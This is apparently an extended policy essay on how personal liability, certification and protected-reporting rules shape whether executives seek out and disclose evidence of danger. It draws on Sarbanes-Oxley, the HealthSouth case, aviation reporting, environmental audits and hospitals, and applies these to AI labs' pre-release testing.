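An executive who tells a subordinate to "use your judgment" about a worrying test result is in much the same position as the first player in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. If the subordinate's bonus also depends on the launch, both gain from the risky choice, as in that game. An executive can also let a lawyer decide whether anyone should run the follow-up test or write up the result. The lawyer offers legal privilege too, which these games don't include. The responsible corporate officer doctrine makes delegation less useful because it bases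 liability on the officer's authority to prevent the violation, regardless of who made the decision.

Using an intermediary can also backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott studied a game in which the decision maker kept the decision but could have a spokesperson announce it. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily for unfair decisions that the spokesperson announced. Garofalo and Rott attribute the extra punishment to the spokespersons' style of delivery. It seems easier to shift blame by delegating a decision than by delegating the job of explaining it.

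### Accountability for results and for method

People can be held accountable for the results of a decision (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability). Under strict liability, a court judges an officer by the outcome. Negligence is closer to process accountability, because the court asks whether she took proper care, but usually only after a bad outcome. A rule that penalizes a missing safety test, whether or not anyone is hurt, imposes only process accountability.

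In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People were most careful and self-critical when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about the reasoning than about a particular result. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to shift their opinions toward it, and those who had already committed themselves to a decision put their effort into defending it.

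This suggests that personal liability may work better before a product's release than afterward. Before release, an executive who expects to justify her testing to an expert regulator has a reason to look for weaknesses in her own case. After she approves the launch, the same accountability may lead her to explain away incident reports. The effect also depends on whom she expects to satisfy. A chief executive who plainly wants to launch is an audience with known views, and she may think about him more than about a court.

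Judging people by results has advantages too. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters judged on their accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those judged on their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made the people who read their contributions more accurate. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those judged only on accuracy.

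Forecasters can learn from results because they soon find out whether they were right. An AI executive may release many models without a catastrophe and learn little about whether her tests were adequate, so the main advantage of outcome accountability is probably weaker for her. The finding about sharing seems more relevant, because a safety record is useful only if other people can understand and act on it. But these forecasters did not have to worry that a prosecutor would read what they wrote.

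A signature can change behavior even without a legal penalty. In *Can a Code of Ethics Improve Manager Behavior and Investor Confidence?* (Davidson and Stevens, 2013), participants playing investors could entrust money to participants playing managers, who decided how much to return. A code of ethics improved the managers' behavior and the investors' confidence only when managers could publicly certify that they would follow it. This supports the idea that officer certification works partly by making a standard feel personal. But the managers were promising to behave well, while an officer who certifies a safety report vouches for facts she mostly learns from other people. The experiment doesn't show whether having to sign would make her question those people harder.

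### Small stakes and the threat of prison

In Dana, Weber and Kuang's game, a fair choice cost one dollar. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main punishment sessions, Zurich students earned about 23 Swiss francs on average, and the harshest possible punishment was 21 francs, or about $17 at the time. Larger stakes could change behavior in either direction. An executive who might go to prison is unlikely to overlook the question of testing, so inattention should cause less ignorance. But she also gains more from deliberate ignorance if the law punishes her only for dangers she knew about.

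The hidden-information games show that some people avoid learning about harm even when they have no legal reason to, so repealing a liability rule would not make everyone look for danger. The games were not designed to measure the effect of liability, since the standard version doesn't penalize anyone for knowing. Bartling and Fischbacher came closer to measuring the effect of a personal penalty by comparing behavior with and without punishment. Their evidence that punishment encourages delegation is fairly strong for a laboratory result, but their players had no hidden danger to investigate.

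Information in these games also arrives at once, is always correct, and leaves no document that an opponent could demand. A dangerous-capability evaluation takes time and money, may give an ambiguous answer, and involves staff who will know the result whatever the executive prefers. It can also lead to a fix, whereas the chooser in the laboratory can only give up some money. These differences probably make real executives more willing to look than the students were, at least when a fix is cheap. The games provide very little evidence about how candidly an executive would write down what she found, because the choosers never had to report what they learned.

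A more informative experiment would randomly vary whether a player's penalty for causing harm depended on what she knew. She could pay for an imperfect test and a repair, and she would write a report that the person punishing her might later read.

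## Sarbanes-Oxley: what happened when chief executives had to certify

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the largest real test of officer certification. Congress passed it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Since August of that year, the chief executive and finance chief of every US public company have had to sign a statement with each annual and quarterly report. The Act concerns false accounts rather than dangerous products, but in both cases people inside a firm often know about a serious problem before outsiders do. Accounting is also useful to study because a company that publishes seriously wrong accounts has to correct them in a restatement, which lets researchers check whether its officers had given any warning.

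### What the officers sign and what they risk

Under section 302, now part of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the two officers state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of an important fact and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who knew little could safely sign that statement alone. But the officers also certify the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate, such as having one employee record payments and another approve them. They certify that they designed these controls so that important information reaches them, and that they evaluated the controls within the previous 90 days. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls and about any fraud by managers, however small. An officer who doesn't learn of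 problems because she never set up controls to bring them to her attention has therefore signed a false statement.

Section 302 sets no penalty of its own. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, enforces it through civil cases. *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), by the law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that it covers careless false certifications as well as deliberate ones. Section 906, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, requires a second signed statement and adds criminal penalties, but only for an officer who knew that the report did not meet the section's requirements. The maximum penalty is higher for a "willful" false certification, but the section does not define how that differs from a knowing one.

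Section 404 applies to the company. Management must assess the controls every year and publish its conclusion, and at larger companies the outside auditor must check that assessment. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists the companies exempt from the auditor's check. They include those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, many with revenue under $100 million, and "emerging growth" companies for up to five years.

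| Section | Requirement | State of mind needed | Personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Both officers certify each report and the controls behind it | Carelessness can be enough | Civil action by the SEC |
| 304 | Both officers repay a year's bonuses and share profits if misconduct leads to a restatement | The text mentions none | The amount they received |
| 404 | The company assesses its controls yearly, and an auditor checks larger companies | Not applicable | None in the section itself |
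| 906 | Both officers sign a second statement with each report | Knowing | $1 million and 10 years in prison |
| 906 | The same | Willful | $5 million and 20 years in prison |

Section 304 comes closest to strict liability, because its text does not require the misconduct to be the officer's own. It may also make the officer reluctant to restate the accounts, since a restatement triggers the repayment.

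A material weakness is the most serious kind of problem a company can find in its controls. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) gives the definition that audit regulators adopted in 2004: a significant deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves more than a remote likelihood that the company will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in its accounts. The accounts may still be correct, so a material weakness, like a worrying safety test, can reveal a danger before anyone has been harmed. A company with even one material weakness cannot say that its controls are effective, and it has to publish its conclusion where investors, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can read it.

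### Signing upward

A chief executive can't personally check the accounts of every subsidiary, so many companies ask lower-level managers to sign statements about their own figures, a practice called sub-certification. The Act does not require sub-certification, but the practice spread quickly. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) reports that over two-thirds of 555 corporate treasury and finance officials surveyed had to certify the information they provided. Having to sign evidently led many officers to demand more from the people below them, at least formally.

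Sub-certification can carry bad news upward because it forces a manager either to vouch for a figure or to say what is wrong with it. A divisional accountant who has kept quiet about accounts that don't add up may speak out when she has to sign for them herself, and headquarters will find it hard to overlook a refusal.

The same signatures can spread blame to subordinates. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that responsibility may fall on someone other than the chief executive, or that nobody will know who is responsible. Stephen Poss, a corporate lawyer, told Compliance Week that some executives think sub-certifications are enough to let them sign their own, and he advised against relying on them that way. The first players in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment escaped most of the punishment by delegating an unfair choice, and a file of signed assurances might protect a chief executive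 similarly. Sub-certification might also discourage whistleblowing, if an employee who sees her boss sign for a false figure feels that the problem is now his.

Firms can also fail to act on problems that their staff have already found. An accounting-controls specialist writing for First Reference says that staff frequently know about potential material weaknesses when the chief executive and finance chief certify, but either nobody reports the weaknesses to the two officers or the officers ignore them.

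### Evidence that certification brought problems out

Ge and McVay searched company filings from August 2002, when section 302 took effect, to November 2004. They found 261 companies that had disclosed at least one material weakness, with 493 deficiencies among them. Before the Act, companies generally had to disclose serious control problems publicly only when they changed auditors, so most of these companies would probably have disclosed nothing without the Act.

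The disclosures were often specific and unflattering. Interpublic Group, an advertising company, used three separate parts of its 2003 annual report to discuss its failure to process and monitor transactions between its subsidiaries. Companies commonly admitted that they lacked qualified accounting staff, had poor rules for when to record revenue, or let one person do jobs that should have been separate. Disclosing companies tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others.

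This is probably the best evidence on the effect of the signature itself, because the yearly assessment and the auditor's check under section 404 had not yet begun. Ge and McVay say the disclosures are unsurprising given that officers risked up to 20 years in prison. But they had no comparison group of companies whose officers did not have to certify, and toward the end of the period many companies were also preparing for section 404. They also could not tell whether officers had searched harder or had only published what their accountants already knew. Of those 261 companies, the 238 with industry data made up about 4 percent of the companies in the main financial database.

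Later research suggests the disclosures were informative. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) reviews studies in which firms that reported weaknesses issued less accurate guidance to investors and had less reliable accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on estimates rather than cash received or paid. *Internal Control Weakness and Cost of Equity* found that firms disclosing a weakness had a marginally higher cost of equity, the return investors require for holding their shares. The disclosure may not have caused that difference, since small and unprofitable firms are risky investments anyway.

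Reported weaknesses also gave some warning of fraud. Donelson, Ege and McInnis examined about 14,000 audit opinions on the controls of large and mid-sized companies, and looked for frauds that came to light within three years. According to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017), auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds, or 28 percent, came to light. In three-quarters of those 36 cases, the fraud was already under way when the auditor reported the weakness. Most weaknesses reflected ordinary errors and did not lead to a fraud case.

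That warning came from auditors whom the law required to look for problems, so it is little evidence of whether an executive threatened with personal liability will look for them herself. The fraud cases also show a limit of officer certification. Legal actions named the chief executive in 111 of the 127 cases, so in many of these companies the person certifying the accounts was allegedly part of the fraud.

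### Most firms with a weakness did not report it

Disclosure counts miss companies that had a weakness and kept quiet. To address this, Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, started with companies that had restated their accounts because of a control weakness. Each company must have had a weakness while its accounts were wrong, so Rice and Weber could check what management had written in the original reports.

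Only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a material weakness. The others had stated that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share reporting one fell over time, even though companies and auditors were gaining experience with the rule.

Some of the companies that failed to report a weakness may not have noticed it, since a weakness is much easier to see after it has produced an error. But incentives seem to have mattered too. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money from outside, if they were large, or if they paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the company had recently changed its auditor or its management. New managers may be more candid because they can blame a weakness on their predecessors. If so, personal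 exposure was making established managers less candid, though new managers may also just notice more problems.

### Firms that warned investors fared worse

Rice and Weber then worked with Biyu Wu on *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), which compared what happened after a restatement to companies that had kept quiet and companies that had given a warning. If the law were working as Congress intended, the companies that had kept quiet should have suffered more. The researchers found no evidence of this, and most of the penalties they studied were more likely for the companies that had disclosed.

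The sample was 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134, or 20 percent, had reported a material weakness beforehand. Of the 525 that had not, 314 admitted to one when they restated. Excluding the 211 companies that never acknowledged a weakness raises the share that reported one beforehand to 30 percent, close to the figure in the earlier study.

The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* gives the size of each difference but does not specify whether the figures are percentage points.

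| Consequence after a restatement | Who mainly bears it | Increase if the company had disclosed a weakness |
|---|---|---:|
| Chief executive or finance chief replaced within a year | The officer | 15 to 26% |
| Class action lawsuit | The company and its insurers | 5 to 10% |
| SEC enforcement action | The company, its officers or both | About 6% |
| Change of auditor | The auditor | 6 to 9% |

The largest difference is in executive departures, the only consequence that plainly falls on executives. Departure is a career penalty rather than a legal one, and the executive may have been fired by the board or left by choice. The evidence on SEC sanctions is weaker than the rest, and the other rows concern the company or its auditor. The study therefore shows much more about how candor may harm an executive's career than about her risk of a fine or prison.

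Rice and colleagues think disclosure hurts because an executive who has reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later that she didn't know about it. Investors who sue over false accounts have to prove intent, and Weber told UConn School of Business that the SEC also finds it much easier to pursue managers who admitted in advance that something was wrong. The fines Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed would instead favor a company for having such a record.

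### What restating companies can and cannot show

Both studies include only companies that restated their accounts. They leave out companies that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and never published a false figure, which are the companies for which disclosure worked best. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

This can make disclosure look riskier for an executive than it is. Suppose that 10 of every 100 companies that hide a weakness later restate, compared with 5 of every 100 that disclose it, because disclosure pushes them to fix the problem. Suppose also that 40 percent of chief executives lose their jobs after a restatement if they hid the weakness and 60 percent if they disclosed it. A study of restating companies would find that disclosure was dangerous. Yet 4 in 100 of the executives who hid a weakness would lose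 their jobs this way, and only 3 in 100 of those who disclosed one. (The figures are invented, and they leave out executives whom a board fires over the disclosure itself.)

Companies that disclose may also have worse problems. Rice and Weber found that companies in financial distress, or with a history of accounting trouble, were more likely to report a weakness. Such companies might replace their executives and attract lawsuits whether or not they had disclosed a weakness. Rice and colleagues controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction to the restatement. They also found the same pattern among companies with evidence of intentional misstatement. These checks weaken the objection, but they can't rule out differences that don't appear in the accounts, such as a board already losing confidence in the chief executive.

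The samples may even distort the findings about auditors. Ge and McVay found that companies with large auditors were more likely to disclose a weakness, and suggested that these auditors search harder because they have more to lose in court. Rice and Weber found that clients of the largest auditors were less likely to disclose one. One possible reason is that good auditors catch most errors before publication, so their clients that restate are the unusual cases where the audit failed.

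I would expect less disclosure from executives in an industry without these accounting rules.

Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls every year, so an executive at a public company has little opportunity to avoid looking for weaknesses. At larger companies, an auditor assesses the controls too. Even so, about two-thirds of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample failed to report their control weaknesses.

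The auditor's check seems to help. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that, among companies that had claimed effective controls, the restatement rate was 46 percent higher where only management had assessed them. GAO looked at 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Ineffective controls and material weaknesses appeared in 73 percent of those from companies exempt from the auditor's check, compared with 59 percent of the others. Exempt companies are usually smaller and have fewer accountants, which could explain part of both differences. The check also adds to audit fees, which rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company in GAO's sample lost its exemption.

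### HealthSouth and the rarity of punishment

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Act. He had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs testified against him (PBS, *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*). Scrushy blamed his subordinates, including all five finance chiefs (Lawrence Journal-World, *Former HealthSouth chief executive acquitted on all counts in fraud case*). In 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 charges, which CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* called a surprise setback for prosecutors.

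The verdict reveals little about the certification charge, which was one of three dozen on a 37-page form. In The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, securities lawyer Timothy Hoeffner said that if jurors had believed Scrushy knew of the fraud, the next logical step would have been to find that he had certified falsely. In a case like this, section 906 allows a longer sentence, but prosecutors must still prove knowledge.

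Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, better illustrates what the threat of prison can do. He told an audience in 2014 that the Act was one of his main reasons for refusing to continue the fraud (The Observer, *Former HealthSouth whistleblower addresses ethics*, 2014). In Business Observer's *Fraud failure*, he calls the certification requirement his "wake up call" and says he quit two weeks before he was due to sign but came under pressure to stay. But the threat did not stop the false certification. The Department of Justice charged Smith with taking part in filing one on August 14, 2002, and believed the charge was the first of its kind in the country.

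Smith was later the first person to tell the government about the fraud, according to prosecutors quoted in *Former HealthSouth CFO Gets 27 Months*. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison. JURIST's *HealthSouth whistle-blower sentenced to 27 months in prison, $1.5 million fine* (2005) called this the harshest sentence in the case up to then, although prosecutors had asked for five years. They said he would have deserved more if he had not come forward. An executive watching the case could reasonably have concluded that denying knowledge was safer than confessing.

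The SEC can enforce section 302 without proving that an executive knew a certification was false, but it has rarely used that advantage. Steinberg and Steinberg count fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs for false certification from 2020 to 2024. The agency brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. It has never brought a case solely over a careless certification, and has apparently brought only one solely over a knowingly false certification. It usually adds the charge to a fraud case, and the defendants are usually officers of small companies. In the full article, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) call enforcement against the chiefs of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent."

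Stricter enforcement could reach executives who certify reports without reading them. In an early case, the SEC sued in 2004 over false filings at Cedric Kushner Promotions, a boxing promoter. *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004) reports the allegation that the company's chief executive signed the annual report and the certification without reading either or doing anything to check them. Section 302 directly covers this kind of ignorance, because the officer certifies that she has reviewed the report. But the SEC's complaint also alleged fraud, and a lawyer who examined it thought the agency would probably have sued even without the certification rule.

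In practice, executives at large companies have faced a severe penalty, mostly for knowing misconduct, that officials almost never impose. The weak results from later years therefore don't show how executives would respond to a rule that regulators enforced. In 2002, though, nobody knew how rare enforcement would be. Weber notes that reported weaknesses declined after the first years, when people still remembered seeing executives in handcuffs. Fading fear could explain the decline, but so could better controls or the looser audit standard that regulators adopted in 2007 to remove procedures they considered unnecessary.

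Steinberg and Steinberg's count ends in 2024, so it doesn't capture any change in SEC enforcement during 2025 and 2026. The 2025 debate in Congress was about cost. GAO wrote its report for a House subcommittee chairman while lawmakers were considering further changes to encourage companies to go public. Cunningham (2025) discussed pending bills on thresholds in testimony to the same subcommittee. Raising the exemption thresholds would exempt more companies from the auditor's check, though their officers would still have to sign.

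## Reporting in aviation, environmental law and medicine when the reporter is protected

Weston Smith, who first told the government about the HealthSouth fraud, still went to prison. Lawmakers and regulators in aviation, environmental law and medicine have instead promised people or firms a smaller penalty, or none, if they reveal a problem. Researchers can sometimes compare the number of reports before and after such a promise, so these schemes are the closest thing to experiments on how real organizations treat internal evidence of danger.

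There is good evidence that protecting reporters brings in more reports, some evidence that it uncovers more problems, and little evidence that it reduces harm. The extra reports may describe trivial events or problems the employer already knew about. Even a report that reveals an unknown danger reduces harm only if somebody acts on it.

### US pilots

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, invited pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report hazards. It decided they would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them, so NASA receives the reports and runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else in the report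 that could identify people. The FAA does not ask for names, and it says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

A pilot also gets some protection if the FAA learns of her mistake from someone else. Suppose she strays into restricted airspace and a controller notices. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she can prove that she reported the event to NASA within 10 days. The violation must also have been accidental, and the FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or events that show she is not competent to fly. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

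The 10 days start when the pilot knew of the violation or should have known of it, so she can't gain time by avoiding the facts. But the scheme covers only accidental violations, which makes it a poor model for executives. Unlike a pilot who misreads an altitude, an executive who releases a product despite a worrying test has usually made a deliberate decision.

The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*, but there are no earlier figures to compare them with. Pilots also have a reason to report trivial events, because filing is free and the dated strip they get back can protect them from a penalty. The FAA says that fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the system's database. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 2004 GAO finding that neither agency had a formal national program for evaluating whether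 the system worked.

### Denmark's 2001 law

Denmark offers a clearer comparison. Before 2001, the press could obtain a Danish pilot's report on request, and prosecutors could act on it if it revealed a breach of aviation law. In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting. A parliamentary subcommittee asked the association to explain them, and a new law took effect in August 2001.

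Danish law requires pilots, controllers, aircraft mechanics and airports to report safety problems, and they risk a fine if they don't. In return, prosecutors cannot use a report against the person who filed it, employers cannot discipline that person because of it, and an official who reveals it commits an offense. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), reporters must file within 72 hours and have no immunity for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Employers can still retrain reporters or take them off the job if a report suggests that they are no longer competent.

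Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records an increase of more than 75 percent in reports about flight operations over the system's first two years. The aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, about 24 percent of which concerned air traffic control.

*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by GAIN, a safety network of governments and aviation companies, found that air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

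The smaller increase, in reported losses of separation, is more informative. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have concerned losses of separation, so most of the 980 described kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported, including small deviations and technical faults. Losses of separation are serious, and they probably did not triple in a single year. If their true number stayed about the same, controllers had not reported roughly two-thirds of them before.

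Analysts also found many cases in the reports in which an aircraft or vehicle might have ended up on a runway at the wrong time, and the authority and aviation service companies took action. Nobody showed that accidents became less common, but Denmark had only about 1,700 registered aircraft, so two years of accident figures would probably have revealed little.

The duty to report, the confidentiality and the immunity were introduced together, so the figures can't show which of them mattered most. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, also set up an investigation department with six investigators, let controllers report from any computer, and briefed them twice a year on what it had learned.

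The law gives people a reason to report each other's mistakes as well as their own. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller keeps her immunity only if she reports it too. She can't count on the pilot's silence, so reporting is her safest choice. A rule for executives could work the same way, since several people usually know about an alarming test result.

Other reporting systems seem to have had similar results. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* notes that all those that became confidential recorded a huge increase in reports, although agencies may be more likely to publish successes than failures. New Zealand's aviation authority decided to punish only reckless conduct, but the country's aviation law still made carelessness an offense. The authority told GAIN that many people thought twice before reporting because of this, and it wanted the law changed. An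 agency's promise of leniency may not reassure people much while the law still makes their conduct an offense.

### Environmental audits

US environmental regulators faced a similar problem, but with firms instead of individuals. Firms called for protection after cases like that of Coors, which Colorado tried to fine for violations the company had found in its own review. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes how several states responded by making environmental audits privileged. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to do that and offered lower fines instead.

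Under the EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing*, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company avoids the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the offense if it finds the violation through a systematic audit, tells the agency within 21 days and corrects the violation, usually within 60 days. If the company found the violation some other way, the EPA reduces that part by 75 percent. The EPA can still make the company pay back any money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy does not cover repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, or violations found through monitoring the law already required.

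State laws vary in what they protect. Audit privilege keeps audit documents out of court, and unlike attorney-client privilege it does not depend on a lawyer's involvement. Immunity cancels the penalty for a violation that the company reports and corrects. Some states instead passed "self-policing" laws, which reduce penalties on conditions much like the EPA's. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) reports that 43 states had adopted at least one of these protections. Twenty-two had immunity laws, and all but two also had privilege.

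Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, compared the federal policy with the state laws. She used data from 1992 to 2001 on about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large amounts of hazardous waste to estimate how each policy changed a typical facility's yearly chance of an inspection and of a violation.

| Policies in force | Chance of inspection | Chance of violation |
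|---|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| Federal policy | 31% | 18% |
| Federal policy and state privilege | 28% | 15% |
| Federal policy, state privilege and state immunity | 32% | 16% |
| All of these and a state self-policing law | 22% | 12% |

The state laws had a more significant effect than the federal policy, which changed compliance significantly in only two EPA regions, for the better in one and for the worse in the other. Stafford suggests that many state laws worked better because they made audits privileged. In states that granted privilege but not immunity, violations fell even though inspectors visited less often, perhaps because more firms ran audits and fixed problems early.

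However, Stafford had no data on how many facilities ran audits. She counted only violations that inspectors found, and she counted a paperwork error the same as a dangerous leak. Privilege could also lower that count by denying inspectors documents that would have helped them decide where to look.

Guerrero and Innes avoided some of these problems by studying toxic emissions from 93 industries across all 50 states from 1989 to 2003. Depending on the model, privilege reduced emissions by about 8 to 16 percent, while complete immunity raised them by about 5 to 12 percent. Self-policing laws seemed to reduce emissions too, but the evidence was less consistent. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), also finds that privilege tends to reduce pollution.

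These results suggest that keeping an audit secret does less damage than forgiving the violation. A firm with privilege can look for problems without creating a document its opponents can use, but it still has a reason to prevent pollution because regulators can punish violations they find themselves. Complete immunity removes much of that reason. The emissions figures come from the companies' own reports, so the findings depend on privilege not changing how honestly firms report.

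### Which firms turn themselves in

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the federal policy between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short. But many of these disclosures may have been of little value. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined cases from 1994 to 1999 and found that the typical disclosed violation was minor, such as failing to send the EPA a required report. Measured by the fine before any reduction, the violations firms disclosed were less serious than those the agency discovered itself.

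Firms seem to disclose violations mainly when they fear getting caught. Toffel and Short describe their earlier finding that facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when an EPA program had singled them out. In one such program, the agency urged small steel mills by letter to report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections." Leniency probably works only if firms also face a credible threat of getting caught. If a firm has only a 10 percent chance of getting caught, disclosure saves it money only if the fine falls by more than 90 percent.

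Toffel and Short also found that, under the Clean Air Act, regulators inspected a facility less after it disclosed a violation, and its compliance record improved. That improvement could partly reflect goodwill, since an inspector who trusts a company may write up fewer violations.

A 2008 version of the paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, used a better measure of harm, counting abnormal events that released toxic chemicals, such as tank ruptures and spills. Toffel and Short found that these events became less common on average among facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. They found strong evidence of this among facilities with clean past records but none among those with worse records. In the final version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that disclosing firms improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

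This is some of the best evidence that protected disclosure is associated with less harm, but it does not show that the protection caused the improvement. Firms choose whether to disclose, and a careful firm may be more likely both to report a violation and to prevent the next spill. Disclosure may help regulators identify firms that are already careful more than it improves the others.

Regulators disagree about how to interpret a firm's self-disclosure. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat one as a "red flag." One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a firm that had reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious.

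Findings also differ on which facilities gain most from disclosure. Toffel and Short found that inspections fell most for facilities with strong records. Stafford found in *Should you turn yourself in?* (2007) that, among hazardous-waste facilities that disclosed violations, those with good records got a smaller reduction in inspections than those with poor records. Her result fits Pfaff and Sanchirico's warning that firms may report minor violations as a distraction.

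### Hospitals

Medical law protects reporters more through secrecy than through immunity. When treatment goes wrong, a committee of doctors may review what happened. US states generally have a peer-review privilege, which keeps such a committee's discussions and records out of malpractice lawsuits, though the details vary. The patient can still use her medical chart and question witnesses. Federal courts have mostly refused to recognize the privilege in cases under federal law, so doctors can't be sure that what they tell the committee will stay private.

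Congress added a national protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organization, a federally registered body that looks for patterns across many hospitals. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain this material or use it in court. A person who knowingly or recklessly reveals it can be fined, and the Act bars hospitals from retaliating against employees who report in good faith.

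The Act does not cover medical charts or records that the hospital keeps for other purposes. A judge can release protected material in a criminal case if it contains important evidence of a crime that prosecutors can't reasonably get elsewhere. The Act does not give anyone immunity for the error itself. In this respect it resembles audit privilege more than the Danish aviation law.

There is much less evidence that these protections increased reporting. In 2012 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, which examined harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of the harmful events. In most of the other cases, staff had not considered the event reportable.

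Patient safety organizations were just starting in 2008, so this finding doesn't test the 2005 Act. But state peer-review privilege was long established, and most harm still went unreported. As in the laboratory experiments, inattention seems to have been a large part of the problem. A clear list of events that staff must report, like those the Danish regulator issued to each profession, would address inattention more directly than removing a penalty.

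### Patients, neighbors and other victims

The main objection to these schemes is that an injured person may need the protected information to prove her case. For the opponents' view of audit-privilege laws, Stafford cites Richard Dahl's 1999 article, subtitled *The Right to Know Nothing*.

The aviation schemes reduce this conflict by excluding accidents, so they mostly protect reports of events that hurt nobody. The Danish regulator also publishes anonymised statistics twice a year. The conflict is sharper in hospitals, because a review often begins after a patient has been harmed. Florida's voters responded in 2004 by giving patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the 2005 federal Act did not take that right away.

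The pollution figures weaken the objection, because if privilege reduced toxic emissions, people living near factories probably gained on the whole. But the studies did not measure whether those who fell ill anyway lost lawsuits that the audit documents would have helped them win.

A hospital can also tell a patient what went wrong without opening its committee's discussions to her lawyer. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the program may not account for the whole drop. The result is still evidence against the assumption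 that admitting errors to patients must lead to more lawsuits.

### Why executives gain little protection

Most of these schemes protect front-line staff or the firm, so they offer only indirect evidence about executives. The Danish law covers people such as pilots and controllers, who can usually describe a mistake without admitting to a business decision. A hospital executive's analysis of an error might be privileged under the 2005 Act, but she would remain liable for her own part in the error.

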